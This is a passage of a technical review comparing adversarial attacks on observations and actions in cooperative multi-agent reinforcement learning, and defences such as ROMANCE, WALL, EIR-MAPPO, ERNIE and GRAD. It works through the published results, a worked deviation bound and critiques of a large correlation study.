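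4. For the next three steps, it forces the helpers to take harmful actions too.

The WALL defence trains a team against this attack. The actions are discrete, and as in ROMANCE, the training covers errors in an agent's own action and in its teammates'. In one illustrated game, the attack keeps the chosen helpers from responding, and other units learn to move in and protect them.

The following win rates are averages over the same six maps, with five training runs per method. The random defence trains a team while randomly chosen agents take random actions, and RARL trains the team against a single learned attacker.

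| Training | No attack | Random attack | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| RARL | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| RAP | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL even beat ROMANCE against EGA, the attack ROMANCE had trained on. Against Wolfpack, ROMANCE did no better than training with random actions. Training against varied attackers had not prepared it for a different way of corrupting actions. An action defence therefore can't be assumed to work against every action attack, let alone against false observations.

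The two attacks have different kinds of budget, however. ROMANCE's K limits the number of altered actions, while Wolfpack's budget limits the number of steps on which it attacks, and it can alter several actions in one step. On the map with the Marauders, Wolfpack strikes twice per game, each time altering one agent's action and then the actions of four helpers for three steps. That allows up to 26 altered actions, compared with eight in Yuan and colleagues' tests on that map. Some of Wolfpack's extra damage, and some of WALL's extra robustness, may come from this extra corruption. But Lee, Hwang and colleagues also tested a version of WALL trained against attacks on randomly chosen helpers at random times, and it was less robust than WALL on both maps they tried. The choice of victims and timing therefore seems to matter as well.

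ROMANCE's measured benefit also differs between studies. Under EGA, the undefended team won 32% of games in Yuan and colleagues' tests but 70% in Lee, Hwang and colleagues' tests on the same maps. ROMANCE therefore added about 51 percentage points to the win rate in the first study and 18 in the second. Both studies retrained the attackers and the teams, so the attackers in one study may have been weaker than those in the other.

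EGA and Wolfpack both force agents to take the actions that the team's own value networks rate worst, but QMIX's estimates can be unreliable for poor actions, as Lee and colleagues (2026) point out. In their examples, such attacks often made units move back and forth, when a consistent retreat would have disrupted the team more. A team that survives either attack may therefore not have faced the worst possible actions. When Lee and colleagues retrained WALL for longer, it often held up against Wolfpack but did much worse under their own combined attack.

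### Working out which teammate is corrupted

ROMANCE and WALL teams have to respond to strange behaviour without any explicit estimate of who is under attack. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) add such an estimate. In a Bayesian game, each player has a hidden type, and the others form beliefs about it from what they observe. Here an agent's type is either cooperative or corrupted. The method, EIR-MAPPO, builds on MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO:

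1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm assigns the types, which stay fixed until the end. At most one agent is corrupted, and its teammates don't know which.
2. An adversary policy chooses all of the corrupted agent's actions and learns to minimise the team's reward.
3. Each agent has a belief network that uses its history to estimate the probability that each teammate is corrupted. The algorithm knows the true types during training and uses them to correct these estimates.
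4. Each cooperative agent chooses an action based on its history and its beliefs.
5. The adversary learns faster than the team, so the team keeps training against an attacker that has nearly caught up with its latest policy.

Without beliefs about which teammates are corrupted, a team has to settle for the policy that works best on average across the possibilities. This compromise can be poor, because following a teammate into battle is sensible if it is loyal but disastrous if it is corrupted. Li, Guo and colleagues proved that, as episode length approaches infinity, the belief-based policy does at least as well as the compromise against the worst-case adversary. The proof assumes that agents update their beliefs correctly and start by treating every type as possible. It is less reassuring for short games, where a corrupted agent may do its damage before the others identify it.

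EIR-MAPPO protects agents only against their teammates' errors. When an agent is corrupted, the algorithm stops updating that agent's cooperative policy, so the agent doesn't learn to limit the damage from its own faulty actions. During training, the attacker can take complete control of one agent for a whole episode.

Li, Guo and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO on three games with discrete actions: a simple matrix game, a task in which four agents collect food on a grid, and a StarCraft battle with four marines against three. They trained each team five times, fixed its policies, and attacked each of its agents in turn with a learned worst-case adversary. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward achievable under attack in all three games. It also matched a version that was told which agent was corrupted, which suggests the belief network identified that agent well enough. A version without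 beliefs did worse. In the StarCraft game, that version's marines spread their fire over two enemies, while the EIR-MAPPO marines concentrated on one at a time.

These experiments also tested M3DDPG against a corrupted teammate, which its original tests did not include. The corrupted marine could walk away from the fight and lure two others after it, leaving one marine to face three enemies. M3DDPG ran on MADDPG because its critic didn't fit MAPPO, so some of the gap may come from the underlying algorithm.

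Across a wider set of tests, EIR-MAPPO's average reward exceeded the baselines' by about 25% in StarCraft and 6% in each of the other games. Those averages also include tests with noisy observations, random teammates and attacks transferred from other algorithms, so they don't measure protection against action attacks alone.

The method relies on the same agent being corrupted throughout an episode. Guo, Liu and Zhou's attack on the predator-prey teams targets new agents at every step, so evidence about which agents were corrupted at one step may help little in predicting which will be corrupted at the next.

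## Why might protection on one channel fail to carry over?

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that most work on robust reinforcement learning deals with state attacks. If protection carried over between channels, defences against state attacks would already help against combined attacks. Some carry-over is likely, because a false observation harms an agent by changing its action. A short calculation shows why the carry-over may be incomplete.

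### How far a combined attack can move an action

Suppose a policy μ has no memory and always picks the same action for the same observation. Suppose also that its action changes by at most L per unit of change in the observation. L is a Lipschitz constant like the one in ERNIE's bound, but for the action itself instead of the action probabilities. A state attack with budget εs moves the chosen action by at most L·εs, and an action attack with budget εa then moves it by at most εa more. The executed action a'' is therefore never further from the clean action than

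|a'' − μ(s)| ≤ L·εs + εa

This bound and the worked examples below are original analysis, not published results. The examples use the budgets from the predator-prey chase (εs = 0.02 and εa = 0.05) and assumed values of L.

With L = 10, the state attack contributes 0.20 and the action attack 0.05, for a total of 0.25. A state defence that cuts L to 2 reduces the total to 0.09, the same shift as for the chaser whose force fell from 0.30 to 0.21. No state defence can reduce the total below 0.05, because smoothness has no effect on εa. An action defence makes the team tolerate some deviation but may leave L at 10. In that case, a team trained with deviations of up to 0.05 can face a deviation of 0.25 under a combined attack, five times as large.

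Suppose the loss in return equals the square of the deviation, and the action defence makes the team immune to the first 0.05 of any deviation. The defended team's loss is then the square of the remainder.

| Team | State attack | Action attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (L = 10) | 0.0400 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| State defence (L = 2) | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 0.0081 |
| Action defence (L = 10) | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0400 |
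| Both defences (L = 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.0016 |

Each defence removes a smaller share of the loss from combined attacks than of the loss from attacks on its own channel. The state defence removes 96% of the loss from state attacks and 87% of the loss from combined attacks. The action defence removes all of the loss from action attacks but only 36% of the loss from combined attacks. A team with both defences loses nothing to either attack alone but still loses something when the attacks are combined, so passing both single-channel tests does not guarantee that a team is protected against combined attacks.

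The chase itself gives a rough idea of how large L is in practice. Guo, Liu and Zhou split a total budget between the two channels in different ways and attacked all three agents of an undefended team. A combined attack with 0.03 on each channel did about as much damage as an action attack of 0.08. If equal damage means equal deviation, then 0.03L + 0.03 = 0.08, which makes L about 1.7. Two other pairs of attacks they report with similar damage give values of about 1.8 and 3. This policy therefore seems closer to L = 2 than to L = 10 most of the time, which may leave a state defence little to improve. But the policy must be much steeper in places, because in a separate test with the usual budgets, some executed actions differed from the clean ones by more than 0.40, which requires L to exceed 10 at those points.

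### When two attacks do more damage than their sum

Damage is more than additive when the loss from a combined attack exceeds the sum of the losses from the state attack alone and the action attack alone, with the same budgets throughout. For the undefended team in the table, the combined loss is 0.0625 and the separate losses add up to 0.0425. The extra 0.02 is the cross term from squaring a sum, 2 × 0.20 × 0.05.

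Other loss curves give different results. If loss is proportional to deviation, the combined loss and the sum of the separate losses are both 0.25. If loss is proportional up to a deviation of 0.20 and then stops growing, the combined loss is 0.20, which is less than the sum of the separate losses.

All three cases are plausible. A well-trained policy picks actions near the peak of its expected return, where the curve is almost flat, so small errors reduce the return very little, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. A poorly trained policy may pick actions where the curve is sloped, which makes the loss closer to linear. Every loss eventually levels off, because there is a limit to how badly a team can do. If one attack alone ruins the team, a test can't measure what the second adds, which is partly why Guo, Liu and Zhou avoided the most destructive attacks.

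A defence can fail against a combined attack even when the total damage is no greater than the sum of the damage each attack does alone. Damage greater than that sum does not prove that the attacker coordinated the two channels cleverly, because a squared loss produces it whenever both attacks push in the same direction.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar definition for attacks on several agents: the change in safety cost from altering all their actions together, minus the sum of the changes from altering each one alone. Safety cost measures how badly the team breaks its safety rules. The paper proves an upper bound on the one-step increase in this cost. The bound grows in proportion to L and the observation budget, but with the square of the number of victims, so going from one victim to three multiplies it by nine.

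The measured damage grew much more slowly than the bound allows. In a simulated hand controlled by six agents, the paper's cost-maximising attack on three agents raised the safety cost by 1.6 to 3.2 times as much as the same attack on one, depending on the algorithm, so the damage was at most roughly additive. These attacks added victims rather than channels, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a bound that allows more-than-additive damage as a prediction that it will occur.

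### The case for transfer

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, built a defence called WocaR-RL on the fact that state attacks do harm only through actions. For each state, it first works out which actions the policy could choose if the observation were wrong by up to the budget. It then trains a second critic on the assumption that the attacker always gets the worst of those actions:

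Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[min Q(s', a')]

where the minimum runs over the actions a' that a false observation could induce in the next state s'. They proved that the solution is the policy's exact expected return under the worst state attack. (In practice, WocaR-RL uses a slightly larger set of actions that is easier to compute, which gives a cautious estimate.) For a fixed policy without memory, a state attack is therefore equivalent to an action attack with a limited choice of actions. The defence also worked well on a simulated walker, where its worst-case reward was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's with about half the training samples.

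The same reasoning extends to combined attacks, though this step is again original analysis:

1. A combined attack leaves the executed action within L·εs + εa of the clean one.
2. An action attacker with that whole amount as its budget could have produced the same executed action.
3. The environment would have responded in the same way, and the team would have earned the same return.
4. The worst combined attack therefore can't do more damage than the worst action attack with the larger budget.

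In the worked example, a team that can withstand every action attack of size 0.25 is safe from the combined attack, even if it never saw a false observation in training. This is a strong argument for action defences. It doesn't apply to state defences, because smoothing cannot reduce εa.

Sun and colleagues argue more generally that an agent robust to changes in its policy is robust on both channels, since both kinds of attack amount to such changes. They also warn that an action attacker may still ruin an agent that is robust to state attacks. These claims are compatible because state attacks can produce only some of the possible policy changes. If no false observation within the attacker's budget makes a chaser turn right, training against state attacks never includes a forced right turn, but an action attacker can still cause one.

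They suggested extending their attack to both channels, with one director choosing how to change the policy and separate actors making that change through observations and actions. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) later built this attack for single robots in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. Their defence, GRAD, trained against the combined attack, so we can't tell from its good results there whether training on one channel would have been enough.

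Some defences work whichever channel is attacked. In an example from *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid containing lava, and the attacker can interfere only in two corner regions. An undefended agent passes through one of them, and its return falls from 3 to −100 under a state attack and −160 under an action attack. The optimal defence is a route between the two regions, which still earns 3 under the strongest attack. A team that learns from either kind of attack to avoid dangerous places should gain some protection against both.

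### Budgets that are too small, and defences that backfire

The argument for action defences requires training with a budget of L·εs + εa, but the defences in use train with far smaller budgets. Even if L is only 2, a combined attack in the chase can move an action by 0.09, which is 90 times M3DDPG's training perturbation of 0.001.

A larger training budget is a risky fix because the agents may then fail to learn. The required budget also depends on L, which action training doesn't control. Adding a state defence would help, since cutting L from 10 to 2 reduces the required budget from 0.25 to 0.09.

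A task that requires sharp reactions may not have a good policy with a low L, though. Bukharin and colleagues proved that smooth, nearly optimal policies exist when the environment is smooth, but in their guarantee, halving the allowed loss of return doubles the L that the policy may need.

A state defence also lowers L mainly in the states it trained on. An action attack can push the team into unfamiliar states, where training did not smooth the policy and the state attack may work better. Liang and colleagues similarly object to methods that check each decision separately, because an action can look safe now but lead to a state where the next attack does far more harm. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the bound for a whole episode has an extra term for drift into other states, and that term grows with the square of the observation budget.

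Lowering L can even make things worse. A policy that reacts less to false changes also reacts less to real ones, including the displacement caused by an action attack. As a toy example, take an agent that tries to stay at position zero and whose speed is proportional to the force on it. It observes its position x with an error of up to εs and pushes back with a force of L times what it observes. If the attacker adds a constant push of εa, the agent settles where the two forces balance. The largest displacement the attacker can maintain is

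εs + εa/L

Together, the two attacks displace the agent by 0.025 when L = 10 and by 0.045 when L = 2. The smoother policy's actions (L = 2) deviate less, but the agent ends up almost twice as far from where it should be. Smoothing doesn't help against the state attack alone, which displaces the agent by 0.02 in both cases, and it makes the action attack alone displace the agent five times as far.

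The example shows how a state defence could weaken a team against action attacks, although real policies are more complicated and one that is too steep will overshoot. An action defence rewards strong corrections, so it may raise L and thereby weaken the team against state attacks. Guo, Liu and Zhou propose that robust training may also backfire by giving attackers better gradients to follow.

### Memory and hidden information

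The deviation bound assumes a policy without memory, but agents in partially observed teams usually act on their history. If the latest observation has an influence of 10 and each earlier one has half the influence of the next, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... = 20. The largest possible deviation in the worked example then rises from 0.25 to 0.45. An action defence could in principle still cover this, but only by training with a budget of 0.45. If the policy can keep a false belief indefinitely, such as that the prey is behind a wall, the required budget may be as large as the full action range.

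After an attack on its actions alone, an agent's next observation is accurate and shows where it ended up. An action defence can teach the agent to use that observation to get back on course. A combined attack can push the agent just as far off course and then alter its observation to hide the displacement, so the agent doesn't know that it has anything to correct.

McMahan and colleagues proved that this difference affects how hard it is to find a good defence. If the agent can observe the full state and the attacker can't falsify it, the optimal defence can be computed in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. The agent and the attacker are then taking turns in a game that both can see. If the attacker can falsify observations, the best defence generally depends on the agent's history, and even finding an approximately optimal one is NP-hard, so no efficient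 method is known that works in every case. By contrast, the best attack on a fixed policy can be found in polynomial time for any combination of channels.

Under the equivalence behind WocaR-RL, a state attack on a given policy does the same damage as some action attack, but this doesn't imply that the same policy is the best response to both. An agent trained only with accurate observations has had no practice at working out the true state from unreliable ones.

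Errors that persist in one direction are a particular problem. In the GRAD study, Liang and colleagues limited how much a perturbation could change between consecutive steps, usually to a fifth of the budget. This limit only removes options from the attacker, so it can't make the best possible attack stronger. Yet against a robot trained with WocaR-RL, tighter limits made the learned attack more damaging over much of the range they tried, and the robot tended to fall to one side. The unrestricted attacker had evidently failed to find the strongest attack. GRAD, which was trained against persistent errors, had an average reward under persistent state attacks 45% higher than that of the best alternative. A defence may thus fail against a new pattern of errors on its own channel, even when the second channel isn't attacked.

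### Discrete actions

The deviation bound doesn't apply to discrete actions, which have no numerical distance between them. A small error in the observation either leaves the chosen action unchanged or replaces it with a different one. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) measures this sensitivity with a policy's robust radius, the largest observation error around a state that never changes its decision.

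If a state defence raises the robust radius above εs in every state the team visits, the state attack has no effect, and the combined attack is no worse than the action attack alone. Smoothing cannot guarantee this for continuous actions, where some deviation usually remains. But the robust radius is smallest in states where two actions look almost equally good, and an action attack may move the team into such states.

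The main problem for action defences is how often a state attack can change actions. ROMANCE trains teams against the actions that their value networks rate worst, so a false observation can hardly induce anything more extreme. But in most of the published tests, its attackers alter at most eight actions per episode, while a state attack can affect every agent at every step. If a state attack changed 30% of decisions in a 60-step game with five agents, it would alter 90 actions, more than ten times as many as the team had trained with.

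Attacking both channels doesn't necessarily alter many more actions. If the state attack changes 30% of decisions and the attacker also replaces each action with probability 0.1, the share affected rises to 37% rather than 40%, because some replacements fall on decisions the state attack had already changed. For the combined attack to do more damage than the sum of the two separate attacks, the extra damage would have to come from which actions the attacker changes and when. For example, an attacker with a fixed number of replacements could save them for important decisions that the state attack failed to change.

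### Teammates who respond

In a team, whether protection carries over also depends on which agents the attacker targets. An action defence covers a combined attack on three agents only if it can handle three agents deviating at once. ROMANCE's attackers strike one agent at a time, and EIR-MAPPO assumes that at most one agent is corrupted. A state attack on the whole team produces small errors in every member's behaviour, and neither method prepares a team for that.

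Teammates can make an attack less harmful. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls this cooperative resistance and proves that, for small deviations, the unattacked agents have a response that cancels the increase in safety cost if their actions affect that cost. The proof doesn't show that the agents will find this response. The paper's own attack is designed to account for the response when selecting the victims' actions. It raised the safety cost more than earlier attacks did, without lowering the team's average reward.

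A team's response to an action attack also depends on what its units observe. When a ROMANCE team retreats to wait for its missing Marauder, the other units need to know that the Marauder is missing. An attacker who can falsify their observations could make it appear to be in place, and the team might continue its assault. A combined attack could therefore stop teammates from helping without directly altering their actions. Lee and colleagues designed their StarCraft attack to disrupt coordination in a similar way.

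Smoothing, which trains a policy to ignore small changes in its observations, may also make an agent respond too late to an ally in trouble, because a teammate's real movement looks like any other change. Even a perfectly informed team may find it hard to respond well. McMahan and colleagues note that their results extend to several victims, but that the best joint defence may require the victims to correlate their actions. Agents that act separately, each on its own observations, may be unable to do so once some of those observations are false.

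## Does robustness on one channel predict robustness on the other?

If state attacks do their harm through actions, a team that withstands action attacks should often withstand state attacks too. In October 2025, Li, Mao and colleagues reported 82,620 experiments in which a team's score under attacks on one channel was a relatively poor guide to its score on the other. They concluded that robustness does not generalise from one kind of perturbation to another, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Whether a defence carries over is a separate question, and the few direct tests suggest that action defences do so better than state defences. However, the attacks in those tests differed in strength as well as in channel.

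### How the large study worked

Li, Mao and colleagues trained teams on 18 tasks: six for pairs of robot hands, six for quadrotor drones, three for traffic control and three for keeping voltage steady in power networks. They used MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles. Starting from default settings, they changed one of 15 hyperparameters (choices made before training, such as the learning rate or network size) at a time. The main experiments used no special defence.

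The study's headline figure is the number of tests, not teams. There were 3,060 teams, one for each combination of 34 versions of the training settings, 18 tasks and five random seeds. Each team went through 27 tests: one without a perturbation, 13 with one, and 13 that measured how well the team recovered after a perturbation stopped.

Six of the 13 perturbations target perception and six target actions. On each channel there are three types:

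- Random perturbations add noise to observations or substitute random actions.
- Greedy attacks look only at the current step. On perception, they search for the error that most changes the policy's output. On actions, they pick the one the critic rates worst, or the policy's least likely action if the critic can't rate actions.
- Learned attacks come from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

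Each type targets either every agent with a budget of 0.1 or one agent with a budget of 0.2. According to the paper's appendix, however, the learned action attack fully controls its single victim, which would make it far stronger than the rest. The thirteenth perturbation changes the environment, for instance by giving the drones larger obstacles.

The analysis then had four steps:

1. Record each team's reward under each perturbation.
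2. Put the tasks on a common scale by subtracting the task's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. For every pair of perturbations, calculate the Pearson correlation between the teams' scores. It is 1 if the scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.
4. Compare groups of correlations with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain.

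Correlations were lower between perturbations of different kinds (perception, action or environment) than between perturbations of the same kind (F(2,153) = 9.53, p < .001). In a second ANOVA, attacks on one agent differed from attacks on all agents (F(1,142) = 4.36, p < .05). Recovery scores showed the same pattern (F = 14.51 and 7.00).

The second result also matters for defences, because a team that copes with small errors in every agent may not cope with a large error in one. Li, Mao and colleagues use this result to explain why M3DDPG, which trains on small shifts in all the other agents' actions, fails when a single teammate makes a large error.

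### How much the correlations can tell us

Li, Mao and colleagues call the channels "uncorrelated", but their ANOVA shows only that some correlations are lower than others. Average correlations of 0.5 across channels and 0.7 within them could produce the same result. By a rough calculation from the F values, the kind of perturbation accounts for about 11% of the variation among the correlations, and the number of agents attacked for about 3%.

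The p-values are probably too small as well. Thirteen perturbations form only 78 distinct pairs, but the degrees of freedom imply 156 correlations in the first test and 144 in the second, likely because a 13-by-13 table contains every pair twice. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the F values, to about 4.7 and 2.1. Only the first would still be significant, with p around .01.

A low correlation can also come from the mix of tasks. The common scale in step 2 uses one mean per task for all perturbations together, so it doesn't remove the fact that some tasks are especially sensitive to one channel. Take a made-up example with two teams per task:

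| Task | Team | Score under state attack | Score under action attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | A | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| Robot hands | B | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| Traffic | C | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Traffic | D | 1.0 | −0.8 |

Within each task, the team that does better under one attack also does better under the other. Yet across all four teams, performance under the two attacks has a correlation of −0.98, because state attacks hurt the hands more and action attacks hurt traffic more. Calculating the correlations within each task first would avoid this.

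General skill, by contrast, can raise the correlation between scores on the two channels. The scores are rewards under attack, so a team that is good at the task tends to score well under any mild perturbation. Li, Mao and colleagues found that scores with and without a perturbation were correlated when the damage was small, and that the correlation weakened as the damage grew (r = 0.85 for that trend). A high correlation between scores under two mild attacks may therefore be weak evidence about robustness.

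Even a perfectly measured correlation wouldn't show whether a defence built for one channel also protects the other. Suppose a defence raised every team's win rate from about 20% to about 80% under both kinds of attack. The teams that did best under one attack might still be no better than average under the other, so the correlation could be zero even though the defence worked on both channels. The large study mostly compares ordinary teams with different training settings, and none of its 13 perturbations attacks perception and action together.

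The exception is a set of teams that Li, Mao and colleagues trained with ERNIE, the smoothness defence. Switching from default hyperparameters to the ones that had worked best for undefended teams on the same tasks raised ERNIE's robustness by 66% on average. A difference in tuning could therefore easily be mistaken for a difference between defences, though this comparison doesn't show how ERNIE compares with an undefended team.

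### Which algorithms withstand which attacks

The three algorithms were about equally robust overall, but Li, Mao and colleagues found that MADDPG was more robust to action perturbations, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to state perturbations.

They attribute MADDPG's strength to the way it explores. Its policy is deterministic, and random noise is added to its actions throughout training. The agents therefore keep training with slightly wrong actions, which acts as a mild action defence. MAPPO and HAPPO explore by sampling actions from a probability distribution that narrows as the policy improves, so their agents see few unusual actions late in training.

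If this is right, it is evidence against transfer, since MADDPG's training with faulty actions gave it no advantage over the other two when observations were false. But the explanation still needs to be tested by checking whether more exploration noise helps specifically against action attacks. The study varied MADDPG's noise from 0.001 to 1 and found that the overall effect depended on the task.

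The explanation for the other half of the finding is weaker. Li, Mao and colleagues attribute MAPPO and HAPPO's resistance to noisy observations to the algorithms' centralised critics, but MADDPG has a centralised critic too. The algorithms also differ in other ways. For example, MADDPG reuses stored experience, while the other two learn from fresh games.

MARLSafe, the 2022 StarCraft test suite by Guo, Chen and colleagues, allows a similar but smaller comparison. Besides the reward attack and the "traitor", it includes a state attack that applies FGSM to the agents' observations with a budget of 0.05. The table shows win rates over 32 games for two undefended algorithms, with the average team reward (at most 20) in brackets.

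| Map | Algorithm | No attack | State attack | Traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five units a side | QMIX | 96.9% (19.74) | 9.4% (11.85) | 0% (10.07) |
| Five units a side | MAPPO | 100% (20.00) | 65.6% (17.91) | 0% (11.59) |
| Eleven units a side | QMIX | 100% (20.00) | 0% (9.76) | 6.3% (9.88) |
| Eleven units a side | MAPPO | 100% (20.00) | 31.3% (14.62) | 0% (10.53) |

MAPPO was clearly more robust to the state attack. Guo, Chen and colleagues suggest that QMIX is more robust to action attacks, but this is based on two wins in 32 games on the larger map. MAPPO earned more team reward than QMIX under both attacks on both maps, though its lead was much smaller under the traitor (1.52 and 0.65) than under the state attack (6.06 and 4.86). The traitor did so much damage that the algorithms had little room to differ. These results are compatible with robustness carrying over to some extent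 between channels, or not at all.

### Attacking defended teams on the other channel

A more direct test is to train a team against one kind of attack and then attack it with the other. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) did this in both directions. They attacked EIR-MAPPO, their own defence against action attacks, by adding worst-case noise to one agent's observations, with budgets of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. They also used action attacks against RMAAC, a defence against state attacks from He and colleagues (2023).

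EIR-MAPPO remained robust to false observations, although it was trained without them. RMAAC was robust to false observations but failed against action attacks. Li, Guo and colleagues explain the difference by reasoning that false observations do harm only through the actions agents take, which is also the reasoning behind WocaR-RL.

Li, Mao and colleagues cite this work for the opposite result, even though Simin Li is the first author of both papers. They write that policies trained with EIR-MAPPO "remain vulnerable to observation uncertainties", to support their claim that robustness on one channel doesn't transfer to the other. But the 2023 paper explicitly states that EIR-MAPPO kept its robustness. The citation in the 2025 paper looks like a mistake, and without it that paper loses its main example of a defence that failed to transfer.

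The positive result was clearest in StarCraft and the food-collecting task, where either EIR-MAPPO or the version told which agent was corrupted earned the highest reward in almost every test. However, each of those tests combined only 20 attacks. The ranking was less consistent in the simple matrix game. That game has two equally good ways to coordinate, and a team that always makes the same choice can score well by luck.

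The state attack also targeted only one agent at a time, which favours EIR-MAPPO. An agent misled by false observations behaves strangely, and its teammates have learned to work around such behaviour. The misled agent itself has not been trained to handle false observations, so much of the protection probably comes from the three agents whose observations are accurate. If an attacker misled all four, no agent with accurate observations would be left to compensate.

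A bigger problem is that the two directions weren't equally hard. EIR-MAPPO trained against an attacker with complete control of an agent, then faced one that could only add limited noise to an agent's observations, whereas RMAAC trained on limited noise, then faced complete control. A defence that trains on severe attacks may cope with milder ones on any channel, so attack strength alone could explain the asymmetry. RMAAC's training budget is also unclear, because the paper's text gives 0.5 for StarCraft and the food task but its settings tables list 0.05. A fairer comparison would first adjust the two attacks to do equal damage to an undefended team.

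Bukharin and colleagues found a second case of an action defence that helped against false observations. To their surprise, M3DDPG gave some robustness to observation noise in their games with moving particles. M3DDPG trains with small perturbations, so severe training can't explain this result. But random noise is a weak attack, and M3DDPG might have done worse against an attacker searching for the most harmful error.

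The same paper has an indirect hint about the other direction. One of its traffic baselines, trained with random noise in the observations, did well when the test observations were noisy but poorly when the cars' speed changed. A change in speed alters the environment's dynamics, and Tessler and colleagues showed that one form of action attack is a special case of such a change. Training with noisy observations may therefore be poor preparation for action attacks too, although the speed change was not a deliberate attack.

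### Methods that claim to cover several perturbations

Some defences are called general because they have worked against several kinds of perturbation. This can mean that one trained team withstands every kind, or only that the same method works when applied to each kind separately.

Bukharin and colleagues write that the ERNIE framework protects against noisy observations, changed conditions and malicious actions. They tested each of these separately, using the ERNIE-A extension for malicious actions. When an adversary altered the action of a randomly chosen traffic light 3% or 5% of the time, ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than both baselines. They didn't report how ordinary ERNIE performed under altered actions or how ERNIE-A performed with noisy observations, so their results support each defence only on the channel where it was tested.

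ERNIE's results on noisy observations and changed conditions also partly reflect better learning. The rewards below are for traffic-light teams trained with COMA, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Unchanged | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1.0 | Changed car speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | −93.97 | −108.05 | −113.24 | −108.45 |
| COMA with ERNIE | −78.39 | −86.37 | −102.45 | −91.73 |

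ERNIE is ahead of plain COMA in every column, but it already led by 15.6 points without any perturbation. At a noise level of 0.1, ERNIE lost 8.0 points and COMA lost 14.1, which looks like protection. At 1.0, ERNIE lost more than COMA, 24.1 points against 19.3. With a different car speed, the losses were nearly equal, at 13.3 points for ERNIE and 14.5 for COMA. The standard deviations range from about 3 to 9 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

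Whether ERNIE helped on a larger road network depended on the algorithm it was added to. Bukharin and colleagues trained teams on a two-by-two grid of traffic lights, then moved them to a four-by-four grid. There, ERNIE improved QCOMBO's reward from −402 to −217 but slightly worsened COMA's, from −384 to −394.

The GRAD study by Liang and colleagues, which used five simulated robots, comes closest to a cross-channel test for single agents. GRAD keeps a growing collection of agents and attackers and trains each new one against a mixture of its earlier opponents. Like ERNIE, it has to be applied to each channel separately. Liang and colleagues trained one set of agents against state attacks, another against action attacks and a third against both together.

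The agents trained against action attacks did generalise within their own channel. They had trained only against an attacker that made limited changes to every action, but they still did better than the two methods of Tessler and colleagues when random noise replaced up to 20% of their actions.

Liang and colleagues also tested WocaR-RL, a state defence, against the action attacks. The test was demanding because they trained a new attacker from scratch against each finished robot and reported the median of ten training runs. On the simulated humanoid, GRAD beat the alternatives, including WocaR-RL, by 17% under ordinary action attacks and by 40% when the attacker could change its perturbation only gradually. GRAD's lead is unsurprising, because it had trained against action attacks and WocaR-RL had not. WocaR-RL could trail GRAD by that much and still be far better than no defence. Measuring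 transfer requires comparing WocaR-RL with an undefended robot under the same action attack.

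## What happened when defended predator-prey teams were attacked on both channels?

In October 2025, Guo, Liu and Zhou attacked perception and action simultaneously in teams trained with the defences PAAD, ATLA and M3DDPG. The only related work they cite is the StarCraft suite by Guo, Chen and colleagues, which used one kind of attack at a time. When all three agents in a chase were attacked, the teams trained with the standard MADDPG algorithm lost between 5% and 7% of their return, and the defended teams lost slightly more than the undefended one. Guo, Liu and Zhou concluded that existing defences cannot stop a combined attack and may even make it more effective. Their figures support neither claim, because the differences between the teams are small enough to be due to chance and the defences did not clearly help even against attacks on the one channel each was meant to protect.

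### How SAJA chooses its perturbations

The attack, SAJA, uses the team's own policy networks and critic. It has two phases, which the attacker carries out at every time step:

1. Pick the victims at random and compute the clean action, meaning the joint action the team would take on accurate observations.
2. In the state phase, run 20 steps of PGD on the victims' observations to raise a loss, within the budget of 0.02. At each step, recompute how the agents would respond to the current false state.
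3. Show the agents the finished false state. They choose the action a'.
4. In the action phase, run 20 more steps of PGD on the victims' actions, starting from a' and staying within 0.05 of it.

Both phases use the same kind of loss:

loss = −0.01 · Q(false state, action) + 0.99 · ‖action − clean action‖

The first term rises when the critic gives the action a low value. The critic may be wrong, so the second term instead rises with any departure from the clean action. Guo, Liu and Zhou adapted this term from "maximal action difference", a single-agent attack that Zhang and colleagues designed in 2020 to work without a critic.

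With these weights, the distance term usually dominates, since the critic's estimate would have to change by about 99 per unit of action to have an equal effect. This helps explain how the two phases work together. If a false observation has already lowered a chaser's force from 0.30 to 0.26, the distance term favours lowering it more, because that moves it further from the clean action.

Guo, Liu and Zhou also tried each term almost on its own. Using both did the most damage in 12 of 15 settings with defended teams, and the distance term did more damage than the critic term in 10 of the 15. The gaps were often tiny, but against PAAD with three victims, the critic term left the team with a return of 136.60, compared with 130.49 for the distance term and 130.69 for both.

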